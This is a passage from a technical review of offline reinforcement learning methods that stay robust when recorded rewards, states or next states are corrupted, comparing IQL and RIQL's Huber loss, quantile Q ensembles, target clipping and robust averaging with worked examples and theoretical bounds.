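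| Source data | IQL | DROCO | DROCO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 52.5 | 74.4 | 21.9 |
| Noisy rewards | 49.9 | 70.9 | 21.0 |
| Noisy states | 31.8 | 41.7 | 9.9 |

DROCO's lead over IQL is about the same with noisy rewards as without them, but shrinks by more than half with noisy states. The scores therefore provide no evidence that the Huber loss protects DROCO against either kind of noise. The reward noise was also a mild test, since the random values were at most a thirtieth of the largest ones in the RIQL experiments.

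### Other robust losses

Absolute error is the limit of RIQL's Huber loss as the threshold goes to zero. Its minimiser is the median, which the wrong targets do not affect in either example above. However, its gradient has the same size however small the residual is, so the updates do not naturally shrink as the prediction approaches its target. This slows convergence, which Yang and colleagues blame for the small drop in performance when their loss was closest to absolute error. The median can also differ from the mean on clean data with skewed targets, a problem that the Huber loss shares to a lesser degree.

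Squared loss corresponds to normally distributed errors, and absolute loss corresponds to Laplace errors, which have a kurtosis of 6. The Huber loss assumes a distribution with a normal centre and Laplace tails. Lv and Zhou fitted a logistic distribution to Bellman errors, which leads to a loss whose derivative levels off smoothly, much like the Huber loss's derivative. But they used clean data, so their fits provide little evidence about how that loss would handle wrong next states.

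Some losses go further and reduce the pull of very large residuals to nearly zero. Xu and colleagues' Robust Decision Transformer does this by weighting each training error by a Gaussian function of its size. If the weight is exp(−kx²), a residual x has a pull proportional to x · exp(−kx²), which rises at first and then falls as the residual grows. With k = 0.5, a residual of 1 has a pull of about 0.6, while a residual of 5 has almost none.

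In the 30% example, such a loss would give no weight to the wrong targets if the prediction started near 0, but no weight to the correct ones if it started near −100. This makes the approach riskier for bootstrapped targets, because a correct target can be far from the current prediction while the values are still being learned. Xu and colleagues' model predicts recorded quantities, whose correct values don't change during training, and uses no bootstrapped targets. Its good results on corrupted data therefore don't show how a Gaussian-weighted loss would perform in IQL.

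## Taking a quantile of several Q-functions

The Huber loss limits how much a wrong target can affect a single Q-function. IQL trains two Q-functions and combines them with clipped double Q-learning, which can itself lower the values when next states are corrupted.

### Why IQL uses the smaller of two values

Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, introduced clipped double Q-learning for online learners, which tend to choose overestimated actions. They trained two Q-functions and used the smaller value in the target:

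r + γ · min(Q₁(s', a'), Q₂(s', a'))

On Hopper and Walker2d, an earlier algorithm with one Q-function clearly overestimated the returns its policy earned. Taking the minimum of multiple Q-functions greatly reduced this error.

The minimum also penalises uncertainty. If the two values are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, the smaller one averages m − 0.56σ, so the result falls as the Q-functions disagree more. In *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, An, Moon and colleagues (2021) extended the idea to larger ensembles, where the expected penalty grows to about 1.5σ for ten Q-functions and 3.0σ for 500. When they trained ten Q-functions on a HalfCheetah dataset, the gap between the ensemble's mean and its minimum was much larger for random actions than for actions like those in the data.

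IQL takes the minimum only at recorded state-action pairs, when it updates V and the policy, so it penalizes recorded transitions whose values are uncertain rather than unfamiliar actions. Yang and colleagues argue that this reduces the influence of corrupted transitions because they tend to be more uncertain.

They tested this on Hopper and Walker2d by training IQL with a single Q-function. This version did notably worse than ordinary IQL under most kinds of corruption, but better when next states were corrupted. On Hopper with corrupted next states, taking the minimum of the Q-functions kept lowering ordinary IQL's average Q-value until it was far below zero, which did not happen with a single Q-function.

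### How a small penalty grows

Suppose disagreement makes V lower than Q by a constant p in every state. Each target is then too low by γp, and this error builds up over repeated backups, as the Huber loss's remaining bias does. The total shift in Q approaches

−γp(1 + γ + γ² + …) = −γp / (1 − γ)

At γ = 0.99 this is −99p, where p is the net effect on V after any increase from the expectile loss. The expert Hopper policy in the earlier example had a value of about 300, so a penalty of 3, or 1% of that value, would eventually remove nearly all of it.

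With a constant penalty p, the values eventually stop falling, but they can keep falling if the Q-functions disagree more as the values drop. Suppose the penalty is p₀ + kE, where E is the amount by which Q is already too low. The shift then settles at −γp₀ / (1 − γ(1 + k)), which is about −196p₀ for γ = 0.99 and k = 0.005. If k exceeds about 0.0101, meaning the penalty grows by just over 1% of the error, the values fall without limit.

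*GRAC* (2020) describes how the gap between the two Q-functions can also grow dramatically in online learning and destabilise training. It attributes this to a policy that learns from only one of them. IQL's value learning doesn't use the policy, so the gap there must have a different cause.

Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger knew that taking the minimum could make values too low. They preferred this to overestimation because a policy avoids actions with low values, so the errors tend not to spread. IQL lacks this safeguard because it trains V on the recorded actions, and in continuous data a state usually has only one. If that action's Q-value is too low, V falls and the error spreads to the preceding transition.

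The underestimation also occurs without corruption. *Action Candidate Driven Clipped Double Q-learning for Discrete and Continuous Action Tasks* (2022) describes it as large, and *Revisiting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* (2022) tries to reduce it by averaging the two Q-values instead of taking their minimum.

The single-Q experiment is good evidence that taking the minimum contributes to IQL's collapse on Hopper. It is weaker evidence for Yang and colleagues' explanation that heavy-tailed targets make the minimum keep lowering the values, because in the calculation above, any persistent disagreement between the Q-functions has this effect, whatever the shape of the target distribution.

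### The quantile Q estimator

RIQL replaces the minimum with a quantile Q estimator. It trains K Q-functions, sorts their values for a state-action pair from lowest to highest, and takes the value at position

α(K − 1) + 1

If the position falls between two values, RIQL interpolates linearly. For example, five Q-functions might give 60, 90, 95, 100 and 104. With α = 0.1 the position is 1.4, so the estimate is 60 + 0.4 × (90 − 60) = 72. With α = 0.25 the position is 2, so the estimate is 90. Setting α = 0 gives the minimum, 60, and α = 0.5 gives the median, 95. Ordinary IQL corresponds to K = 2 and α = 0.

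If the values follow a normal distribution, the quantile is approximately a lower confidence bound, meaning the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. Yang and colleagues give the approximation

E[Q_α] ≈ m − Φ⁻¹( ((1 − α)(K − 1) + 0.625) / (K + 0.25) ) · σ

for values of α that fall on a whole position. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations. The table shows the average penalties for normal samples, which this formula matches closely, and the long-run shift each would cause if σ stayed at 1. The shifts are an illustration using the −99p rule.

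| Setting | Estimate in the example | Average penalty | Long-run shift in Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| K = 2, α = 0 (IQL) | – | 0.56σ | −56 |
| K = 5, α = 0 | 60 | 1.16σ | −115 |
| K = 5, α = 0.1 | 72 | 0.90σ | −89 |
| K = 5, α = 0.25 | 90 | 0.50σ | −49 |
| K = 5, α = 0.5 | 95 | 0 | 0 |

By this measure, with five Q-functions, α = 0.25 is only slightly less pessimistic than IQL's minimum of two, and α = 0.1 is more pessimistic. The normal approximation therefore can't explain why RIQL would be much more stable than IQL at these settings.

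Outliers among the Q-functions may explain more. If the lowest value in the example fell from 60 to −300, the estimate at α = 0.1 would drop from 72 to −144, while the estimates at α = 0.25 and α = 0.5 would stay at 90 and 95. To exclude a single extremely low value, α must be at least 0.25 with five Q-functions and at least 0.5 with three.

As the number of Q-functions K grows, the penalty from taking their minimum keeps increasing, while the penalty from taking the α = 0.25 quantile levels off at about 0.67σ.

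### Where the quantile enters RIQL

RIQL replaces Q(s, a) with Q_α(s, a) in IQL's V loss and policy weights. It trains each Q-function separately on the usual target, r + γV(s').

The quantile therefore affects the Q-functions' targets through V, although it doesn't appear in their loss. If the Q-functions disagree about a transition that starts in s, V(s) falls, and so does the target for any transition that leads to s.

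An action's weight in the policy update depends on its advantage, Q_α(s, a) − V(s). Lowering Q_α reduces that weight only if V(s) falls by less, and V(s) learns from the same lowered value. The penalty can therefore reduce the influence of a corrupted transition only if V also learns from similar transitions with smaller penalties.

Yang and colleagues measured the penalty, defined as the ensemble's mean minus Q_α, separately for clean and corrupted transitions. It was larger for the corrupted ones, and it grew as K increased or α decreased. This supports the idea that corrupted data produce more disagreement. But a difference between averages doesn't show how reliably the penalty identifies individual corrupted transitions, and many clean ones could still receive large penalties.

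### Why wrong next states call for a larger α

A wrong state or action leaves the target correct, so the main danger is that the policy learns to imitate a false state-action pair. A strong penalty can help by giving that pair less weight.

A wrong next state puts the error in the target instead. A penalty on Q(s, a) partly corrects the error when the target is too high but adds to it when the target is too low, which is the case for most errors from the adversarial attack. Large errors can also increase disagreement among the Q-functions, which lowers V and the targets that depend on it. A larger α weakens this loop.

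Yang and colleagues' settings for the medium-replay experiments broadly follow this reasoning. They chose α from 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5 separately for each robot and corruption. A user who doesn't know what is wrong with the data would lack this advantage.

| Corrupted entry | HalfCheetah, random / adversarial | Walker2d, random / adversarial | Hopper, random / adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.25 / 0.25 |
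| Action | 0.25 / 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.25 / 0.25 |
| Reward | 0.25 / 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.25 / 0.25 |
| Next state | 0.25 / 0.1 | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.5 / 0.5 |

Outside AntMaze, they used the median only on Hopper with corrupted next states, where ordinary IQL had collapsed completely. In all four AntMaze tasks, they used the median of three Q-functions for corrupted next states. HalfCheetah is an exception to the pattern because it uses the same settings for corrupted next states, actions and rewards.

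For mixed corruption, Yang and colleagues found that α = 0.1 worked best on Hopper and Walker2d with five Q-functions. When only next states are corrupted, they recommend a slightly larger value, such as 0.25, to avoid excessive pessimism. Mixed corruption also includes wrong next states, but they corrupted each of the four entries independently at a rate of 0.2, lower than the 0.3 in the main experiments. As a result, 59% of transitions contained at least one error, but only 20% had a wrong next state. A strong penalty may have helped with the other errors more than it harmed the targets.

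### A quantile of estimates, not of returns

The quantile in RIQL is easy to confuse with quantile regression, which Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, used to learn how the return varies after an action. Their network outputs several quantiles of the return for each state-action pair. To learn the τ-quantile, it minimises

E[u · (τ − 1{u < 0})]

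where u is the sampled target minus the predicted quantile, and 1{u < 0} equals 1 when u is negative and 0 otherwise. The resulting spread describes randomness in the outcomes. Dabney and colleagues state explicitly that it is not designed to capture uncertainty in the value estimate. RIQL has no such loss. It trains every Q-function to estimate an ordinary value and takes a quantile of the results.

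Suppose an action leads to a return of 0 or 100 with equal probability, and the dataset contains thousands of examples of it. Quantile regression would put the 0.25-quantile at 0 and the 0.75-quantile at 100. Five Q-functions trained well with squared loss would each estimate about 50, so the α-quantile of their estimates would be about 50 for any α.

The difference matters for corrupted data. In the earlier example, where 30% of targets are wrongly −100, five Q-functions trained with squared loss would all converge to −30, so their α-quantile would be −30 for every α. Quantile regression at τ = 0.5 would recover the correct value of 0. The Huber loss would bring all five Q-functions close to 0, but the improvement would come entirely from the loss, not from taking the quantile.

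IQL's expectile measures a third kind of variation. Kostrikov and colleagues explain that it describes how Q-values vary across the recorded actions in a state, after averaging over future outcomes.

An ensemble of networks that each learn return quantiles can separate epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited knowledge, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the outcomes. *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) measures epistemic uncertainty by how much the networks' estimates of each quantile differ, and aleatoric uncertainty by the spread of the quantiles after averaging them across networks. Wrong next states could increase the aleatoric estimate even in a deterministic simulator, because similar transitions would appear to have conflicting outcomes.

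*Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents TRACER, an ensemble method in which each member learns a distribution of returns by quantile regression. TRACER then takes an α-quantile across the members. It also gives less weight to transitions whose distributions have high entropy, a measure of spread.

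One TRACER experiment tested whether entropy can identify corrupted data by comparing 32 clean and 32 corrupted transitions in each of 500 batches, with all four kinds of corruption present. The share of batches in which the corrupted group had the higher average entropy rose unevenly during training. Corrupted data tended to have higher entropy even when TRACER didn't use entropy to weight the loss.

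This test compares averages, which is much easier than identifying a single bad record. Suppose entropy is normally distributed in both groups and the corrupted mean is half a standard deviation higher. The corrupted group would have the higher average in about 98% of batches, but a randomly chosen corrupted transition would have higher entropy than a randomly chosen clean one only 64% of the time.

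### When all the Q-functions agree on a wrong value

Disagreement in an ensemble mainly shows how unfamiliar an input is. *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an ensemble as giving similar values where data are plentiful and diverse values where data are scarce. A corrupted state or action can create an unfamiliar input, which the ensemble may penalise. A wrong next state leaves the input (s, a) unchanged, so the input can look as familiar as one from a clean transition.

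RIQL's Q-functions also make similar errors. Their targets all come from the same V and they train on the same batches, so they differ mainly in their random starting weights. If V assigns a value of −100 to a wrong next state, every Q-function trains on the same wrong target. Once they all fit it closely, their estimates no longer differ and the penalty disappears. An and colleagues rely on the same effect for clean data, where training makes the Q-functions' estimates converge on recorded actions.

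Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) give a theoretical reason to expect this in *Why So Pessimistic?*. They analyse ensembles of extremely wide networks that differ only in their starting weights. In their formula, the disagreement between the networks depends on their initial outputs and the similarity between state-action pairs, but not on the recorded rewards. A wrong reward would therefore not increase the disagreement. A wrong next state in RIQL should not increase it either, because it affects the target and not the input to the Q-functions.

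Real networks are narrower and don't fit every target exactly. Corrupted targets may be harder to fit and leave more disagreement among the Q-functions during training, which could explain the larger penalties that Yang and colleagues measured. Still, the argument is consistent with their finding that the quantile helped more against wrong states and actions than against wrong rewards and next states. Measuring the penalty separately for each kind of corruption would test the argument more directly.

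Ghasemipour and colleagues show that training all members on the same pessimistic target can also turn the penalty into a bonus for some state-action pairs. This happened in 221 of 1,000 simulations with small random datasets and linear models. They also compared an ensemble that shares the minimum as its target with their own method, MSG, which gives each Q-function its own target. With four Q-functions, the shared version did about as well as MSG on clean D4RL data for the three robots. With 64, its performance dropped significantly on 7 of 12 datasets, while MSG's remained stable.

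However, separate targets are not enough to protect against wrong next states. MSG uses them, and it still did very badly in Yang and colleagues' experiments with corrupted next states. Its Q-functions all learn from the same corrupted records, and its policy maximises their values instead of imitating recorded actions.

Training each Q-function on a different random half of the data might make their disagreement more informative. With five Q-functions, the chance that all of them train on a particular wrong record is 1 in 32. Usually some would fit the wrong target while others estimated the value from similar, mostly correct transitions. Splitting the data would not reveal systematic errors, such as those in data from a robot with different dynamics, because every half would contain the same mistake.

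## Clipping and trimming the targets

Target clipping restricts either the full target r + γV(s') or only the next-state value V(s') to a fixed interval. This changes the targets themselves, whereas the Huber loss and the quantile Q estimator change how IQL uses them. When a dataset has many records of the same state-action pair, a learner can average their targets with a trimmed mean, which limits the influence of extreme samples. Methods of this kind have the strongest guarantees against wrong next states, but those guarantees cover only tabular and linear models.

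### Three operations called clipping

Reward clipping limits the reward r before the learner computes the target. DQN, for example, limited rewards to between −1 and 1 so that the same training settings could work for games with very different scores. Residual clipping limits how much a transition can change the prediction, and is equivalent to using a Huber loss. Target clipping limits the value that the prediction is trained to match.

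Suppose a transition has a reward of 3 and a prediction of 250, and the true next state is also worth 250, so the correct residual is 0.5. Suppose also that rewards in this task lie between 0 and 6, which limits values to between 0 and 600. The table shows the residual that reaches the update if V assigns the corrupted next state a value of 100 or −5,000.

| Operation | V(ŝ') = 100 | V(ŝ') = −5,000 |
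|---|---|---|
| None | −148 | −5,197 |
| Reward clipped to [0, 6] | −148 | −5,197 |
| Residual clipped to [−1, 1] | −1 | −1 |
| Target clipped to [0, 600] | −148 | −250 |

Reward clipping has no effect because the reward is correct. Target clipping removes most of the impossible error but none of the plausible one.

### The range of possible values

If every reward lies between r_min and r_max, no return can exceed r_max(1 + γ + γ² + …), and the same argument gives a lower limit. In a task that never ends, all correct values therefore lie in the interval

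[r_min / (1 − γ), r_max / (1 − γ)]

Correct targets lie there too, since r_max + γ · r_max/(1 − γ) = r_max/(1 − γ).

At γ = 0.99, this interval is 100 times as wide as the range of rewards. A policy would have to earn the highest possible reward at every step to reach the upper end. If the highest single reward on Hopper is 6, the upper end is 600, twice the value of the expert policy in the earlier example.

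The formula needs a correction when episodes can end early. If the reward is at least 1 per step, the formula gives a lower limit of 100, but the state of a robot about to fall may have a value of only 1. The interval has to include the returns of short episodes, and an interval for V(s') has to include 0, the value after an episode ends. A time limit can narrow the interval. With rewards between 0 and 1 and ten steps left, no value can exceed 10.

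The limits should come from the task's reward function, not from recorded rewards, which may be corrupted. Under Yang and colleagues' random reward corruption, the lowest and highest recorded rewards would give an interval of about −3,000 to 3,000, which is too wide to be much use on Hopper. Discarding the lowest and highest 1% of rewards would barely help, because with 30% of rewards corrupted, the lowest remaining reward would still be about −28. The recorded rewards are safe to use if only the next states are corrupted, but a user rarely knows whether that is the case.

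### What clipping stops and what it lets through

*Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* proves that offline Q-learning with a neural network can diverge to infinity even if the dataset contains every transition along the optimal paths. Clipping stops the targets from following the predictions beyond the clipping interval, which breaks the feedback loop that Yue and colleagues describe.

The estimates can still settle at wrong values. In the earlier example with two states and one shared parameter, every reward was zero, but the estimates grew without limit. Suppose we know only that rewards lie between −1 and 1, so we clip the targets to between −100 and 100. The estimates then settle at about 98 for state 1 and 196 for state 2, although both true values are zero. The estimate for state 2 can exceed 100 because clipping limits the targets, not the predictions.

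Clipping V(s') preserves differences in immediate reward that clipping the whole target can erase. Suppose every reward is 3, but disagreement between two Q-functions makes V lower than Q by 5 in every state. The correct value is 300, but without clipping, Q settles at −195. If the learner keeps the whole target from falling below 0, Q settles at 0, whereas applying the same floor to V(s') makes Q settle at 3, the immediate reward.

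Neither version corrects a wrong value that lies inside the interval. In the other two-state example, wrong transitions to a state with value 0 pull a value of 100 down to about 3. All the targets lie between 0 and 100, so clipping changes nothing. Clipping also fails to correct a Hopper transition that wrongly ends in a nearly fallen state, because a low value is possible for such a state.

### A Q-learning method with a guarantee

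The strongest theoretical result for wrong next states comes from Maity and Mitra (July 2026). Their method, BR-Async-Q, is a form of tabular Q-learning. It learns online from a stream of T transitions generated by a fixed behaviour policy.

Each recorded reward is corrupted with probability ε_R and each recorded next state with probability ε_Y. Here ε is a corruption rate, not the corruption scale. An adversary can replace a corrupted reward with any number and a corrupted next state with any state in the table. It can base its replacements on everything that has happened so far, but it can alter only records selected at random. The learner always sees the current state and action correctly, so a wrong next state doesn't carry over into the following transition. This matches dynamics corruption as Yang and colleagues define it.

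Ordinary Q-learning updates the table after every transition, which exposes it to each wrong record as it arrives. BR-Async-Q divides the stream into batches and updates the table once per batch:

1. It keeps the Q-table fixed during the batch. For each state-action pair, it collects the recorded rewards and the values of the recorded next states, where the value of a state is its highest Q-value.
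2. It estimates the mean reward with a trimmed mean. Half the rewards determine a lower and an upper cutoff. The method then pulls any reward in the other half that lies beyond a cutoff in to that cutoff, and averages the results.
3. It clips each next-state value to a fixed interval from −B to B, where B is proportional to 1/(1 − γ), and takes an ordinary mean.
4. It clips the estimated mean reward, in case the trimmed mean has failed, and adds γ times the mean next-state value. It then moves the table entry about halfway towards the result.

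Using separate halves in step 2 keeps the cutoffs independent of the rewards being averaged. With plenty of data, the cutoff formula trims a fraction of about 12ε_R of the samples at each end, or 12% if 1% of rewards are wrong. The lower cutoff stays below the upper one only if ε_R is less than about 4%.

Maity and Mitra prove that, with high probability, the largest error in the final table is at most the sum of two main parts. One part comes from having limited data. Apart from logarithmic factors, it is proportional to

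1 / ((1 − γ)^(5/2) · √(λT))

where λ is the probability of visiting the rarest state-action pair. It shrinks to zero as T grows. The other part comes from the corruption and remains however much data the learner collects. Apart from constants that depend on the rewards, it is the larger of

- wrong next states: ε_Y / (1 − γ)²
- wrong rewards: √ε_R / (1 − γ)

The powers of 1/(1 − γ) are the same as in the simple accumulation bounds. This table gives the size of both terms at equal corruption rates, ignoring the constants.

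| γ | Corruption rate | Next-state term | Reward term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 0.001 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 100 | 10 |

The next-state term is larger when the corruption rate exceeds (1 − γ)², which is 0.25 at γ = 0.5 and 0.0001 at γ = 0.99. If rewards are between 0 and 1, no value can exceed 100 at γ = 0.99, so the guarantee is already uninformative when 1% of next states are wrong.

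### Why a known range turns √ε into ε

Suppose we know only that the correct rewards have a standard deviation of σ. Up to a fraction ε of them could lie σ/√ε or more from the mean, so we can't dismiss values at that distance as errors. An adversary who places a fraction ε of the records there moves the average by ε · σ/√ε, or σ√ε. With σ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the distance is 10 and the average can move by 0.1.

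An earlier paper on corrupted rewards alone, *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (Maity and Mitra, 2025), proved that no algorithm can avoid an error of order √ε under these conditions. Its upper bound also grew when some state-action pairs were rarely visited. The newer method uses batches to remove that dependence from the corruption term.

If the learner instead knows that all correct values lie in an interval of width W, it can clip every value to that interval. Each wrong record then moves a sum by at most W, so a fraction ε of wrong records moves the average by at most εW. The proof for next-state values treats the wrong records, which contribute an error of order εW, separately from the correct ones. Clipping leaves the correct values unchanged, so their average approaches the true mean at the usual rate.

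In BR-Async-Q, however, clipping the next-state values has no effect. Maity and Mitra prove that the Q-table stays between −B and B because step 4 limits the estimated rewards. Every next state, right or wrong, has an entry in that table, so its value is already within those bounds. Step 3 therefore computes an ordinary mean, and the protection comes from the bounds on the table. A neural network has no such bounds when it extrapolates to a state that never occurred, so clipping could matter there.

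An ordinary mean can also be a poor choice when the environment is deterministic. In the two-state example with a true value of 100, suppose 1% of the recorded transitions wrongly lead to the state worth 0. The mean gives about 50, because the error builds up over repeated backups. A trimmed mean would discard the wrong 1% and give 100, since all the correct next states are identical. Trimming can therefore do much better than the fixed range unless genuine outcomes vary widely, in which case the fixed range gives a better worst-case bound.

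### The grid-world test

Maity and Mitra tested BR-Async-Q on a grid world with 100 states, 40 actions, mean rewards of up to 10 and γ = 0.5. They corrupted next states by replacing them with states drawn uniformly at random. In one set of runs, they corrupted rewards and next states at the same rate of 0.1%, 0.5% or 1%, and the false reward was −1,000,000. In another, they corrupted rewards up to five times as often as next states, and the false reward was −100,000,000. On average over 100 runs, ordinary Q-learning had very large errors, while BR-Async-Q settled near the correct values.

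These results are weak evidence about the effect of wrong next states, because every corrupted run also contained corrupted rewards. At a rate of 0.1%, the false rewards lower the average reward by about 1,000. Correct values in this problem lie between 0 and 20, so if every state's value were correct, the wrong next states could change an average target by at most 0.01. Next-state errors also matter less at this low discount factor than they would at 0.99. A more relevant test would corrupt only the next states and use a higher discount factor.

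Some experimental settings also fall outside the theory. Maity and Mitra ran the method with 20% corruption, where the printed formula would trim 240% of the samples at each end, so the experiment must have used milder cutoffs. A separate test compared batches of 1,000, 4,000 and 10,000 steps. The problem has 4,000 state-action pairs, so the shortest batches can reach at most a quarter of them, and the method sets its estimates for the others to zero. For a 5% chance of failure, the theorem would require batches of more than six million steps.

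### Guarantees for fixed datasets

BR-Async-Q needs repeated visits to every state-action pair, which an offline dataset rarely provides. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, studied fixed datasets in which an adversary can inspect all the records and replace any fraction ε of them. They assume that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d known features and that episodes last H steps.

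Zhang and colleagues' algorithm works backwards from the last step. At each step, it predicts r + V(s') from the features using robust least squares, a regression method whose error stays limited when a fraction of the records are wrong. It can subtract a penalty where the data are sparse, and it then clips the predicted value to between 0 and the number of steps left. Their guarantee assumes that a robust least squares method with a stated accuracy is available.

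If the data cover all directions of the feature space well, the resulting policy's return falls short of the best policy's by at most the order of H³dε, however much data there is. Zhang and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee a shortfall below the order of dHε, even if only rewards are corrupted. With H = 100, d = 10 and ε = 0.001, and ignoring constants, the upper bound is 10,000 and the lower bound is 1, while the best possible return is 100. The upper bound is therefore useful only when corruption is very rare or episodes are short.

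The factor d appears because the adversary can concentrate on the rarest records. In a table with 4,000 state-action pairs, at least one pair accounts for no more than 0.025% of the data, so an adversary that can corrupt that share of the data can falsify every record of that pair. In BR-Async-Q's analysis, the adversary can alter only randomly selected records, so the corruption term does not depend on the rarest pair.

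When coverage is incomplete, the loss grows with √ε instead of ε, and the algorithm has to know ε in advance. Zhang and colleagues use a choice between two actions to show why the algorithm needs to know ε. Action A makes up a fraction ε of the data and always has a recorded reward of 1, while action B has an average reward of 0.5. Action A may really be better, or an adversary may have changed all its rewards from 0 to 1. A learner that makes the best choice on clean data has to pick A, so it loses 0.5 if the rewards were changed.

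In *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness*, Tran, Nika and colleagues (2026) extend this work to problems with more features than records, where the earlier bounds become uninformative. They assume that only s of the d features matter, and their main bounds depend on s instead of growing as a power of d. Penalties for individual state-action pairs become excessive when the learner doesn't know which features matter, so they use an actor-critic method, which improves a policy and its value estimates in turn.

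### When the policy survives wrong values

The learner needs to find the best action in each state, which it can do even with inaccurate values. In *Exact Policy Recovery in Offline RL*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove that a learner can recover an optimal policy exactly from corrupted data if the corruption causes less error than the action gap. The action gap is the smallest loss from choosing a suboptimal action in any state that an optimal policy visits.

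The learner uses a table, and a fraction ε of the rewards and of the next states can be wrong for each state-action pair and time step. The learner estimates each mean reward with a trimmed mean, which works even if the rewards have infinite variance. It estimates the mean next-state value with an ordinary mean and allows for an error of εH, since values lie between 0 and H. As in BR-Async-Q, the limited range of values, rather than trimming, protects against wrong next states.

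If the correct rewards have a finite moment of order 1 + ν, with ν between 0 and 1, exact recovery requires

2H(Cσε^(ν/(1+ν)) + εH) < action gap

as well as enough data. Here σ measures the spread of the rewards and C is a constant of at least 128. With deterministic rewards, σ is zero and only the next-state part remains. For H = 100 and an action gap of 1, the corruption rate must then be below 1 in 20,000. If the rewards instead have a standard deviation of 1, the same gap requires a rate below about 1.5 in a billion. These are sufficient conditions, so a learner may still find the best policy at much higher rates, but they don't explain good performance with 30% of next states wrong.

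### Median-of-means

Another robust average, median-of-means, divides the samples into K groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages. *Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhu, Wan and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to whole Q-functions by dividing the dataset into K parts, training a Q-function on each and using the median of their values. The method is called ROAM when it evaluates a given policy and ROOM when it learns a new one. A pessimistic form of ROOM uses a lower quantile instead of the median. This resembles RIQL's quantile Q estimator, but ROOM trains each Q-function on separate data.

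Like the theory for the Huber loss, the theory for median-of-means requires only a finite moment of order 1 + ν, here for the rewards. Its main advantage over an ordinary average is that very large errors are much rarer. For a 5% chance of failure, the theorem divides the data into 30 parts, so each Q-function learns from about 3% of the data. Zhu and colleagues found that drawing random samples with replacement worked about as well as dividing the data.

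On D4RL data with heavy-tailed noise added to the rewards, ROOM scored higher than its base method, Sparse Q-learning, in every case, and by about 30% on expert HalfCheetah data. Taking the mean of the separately trained Q-functions did worse than taking the median, so the benefit did not come simply from training an ensemble. In a policy-evaluation test on the cart-pole task, where a moving cart balances a pole, a truncated mean was more accurate than the ordinary mean but generally less accurate than median-of-means.

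These results don't apply to frequent corruption. The median is reliable only while most groups contain no wrong records, so with 30 groups it can tolerate up to 14 wrong records, however large their errors. In the earlier example with 30% of targets at −100, every large group averages about −30, so the median is also about −30. Zhu and colleagues added zero-mean noise and left the next states intact, so their experiments didn't test wrong next states.

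### Clipping in deep reinforcement learning

Deep methods already clip their targets, mainly to keep values stable on clean data. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) trains simulated robot arms to reach goals, partly by replaying failed attempts as if the position reached had been the goal. The reward is −1 at each step until the robot succeeds and 0 afterwards. With γ = 0.98, the correct values lie between −50 and 0, and the method clips its targets to that range. The limits are reliable because the program calculates the rewards itself.

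In *Efficient Sparse-Reward Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with a High Replay Ratio and Regularization* (2023), adding hindsight replay to REDQ, an online method with an ensemble of Q-functions, pushed its value estimates well beyond the possible range. Clipping the targets suppressed this divergence.

Categorical critics restrict both targets and predictions to a fixed range. C51, which Bellemare, Dabney and Munos introduced in 2017, learns probabilities for 51 fixed returns, spaced evenly from −10 to 10 in its Atari experiments. It moves any target return outside that range to the nearest limit. An ordinary Q-function trained on clipped targets can still predict values outside the range. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the theoretical range would be −100 to 100, so using the narrower range gives C51 finer resolution, on the assumption that extreme returns won't occur.

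A search of papers posted since September 2025 found no test of target clipping on corrupted offline data. Xu and Chen, for example, instead try to make IQL and RIQL more robust by changing the optimiser so that it favours parameters around which the loss stays low.

Hopper with corrupted next states would be a good test of clipping. IQL's average Q-value falls far below zero there, even though Hopper earns a bonus for every step it stays upright, so a lower limit near zero would often take effect. Recording the share of targets outside the possible range during an ordinary training run would show how often clipping could act. If most of the harmful targets were inside that range, clipping could help little.

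## How the combined remedies perform on corrupted data

RIQL combines the Huber loss, the quantile Q estimator and observation normalisation, which rescales every state before training. It does not clip targets. On robot data with corrupted next states, RIQL averages about 58 under random corruption, compared with 19 for IQL, and about 54 under adversarial corruption, compared with 9 for IQL. The gains are smaller for other kinds of corruption, and RIQL has no clear advantage over IQL in tests that store each state only once.

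### The full algorithm

Before training, RIQL computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each state dimension over all recorded states and next states together. It then replaces s with (s − μ)/σ and s' with (s' − μ)/σ. Both copies of an uncorrupted state still match because they are normalized with the same μ and σ.

Corruption barely distorts this scaling. For example, random noise at scale 1 has a third of the variance of the dimension it alters, so corrupting 30% of next states with it raises the pooled variance by 5% and σ by about 2.5%.

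RIQL then repeats three updates on batches of 256 transitions:

- Each of the K Q-functions minimises the Huber loss of its own residual, r + γV(s') − Q(s, a).
- V learns by expectile regression on Q_α(s, a), the α-quantile of the K values, where IQL uses the smaller of two.
- The policy imitates each recorded action with weight exp(β(Q_α(s, a) − V(s))).

In the main experiments the policy outputs a single action π(s), so the last update minimises this weight times the squared distance between π(s) and the recorded action. The additions increase training time only slightly, from 8.7 seconds per thousand steps with IQL to 9.2 with RIQL on Hopper.

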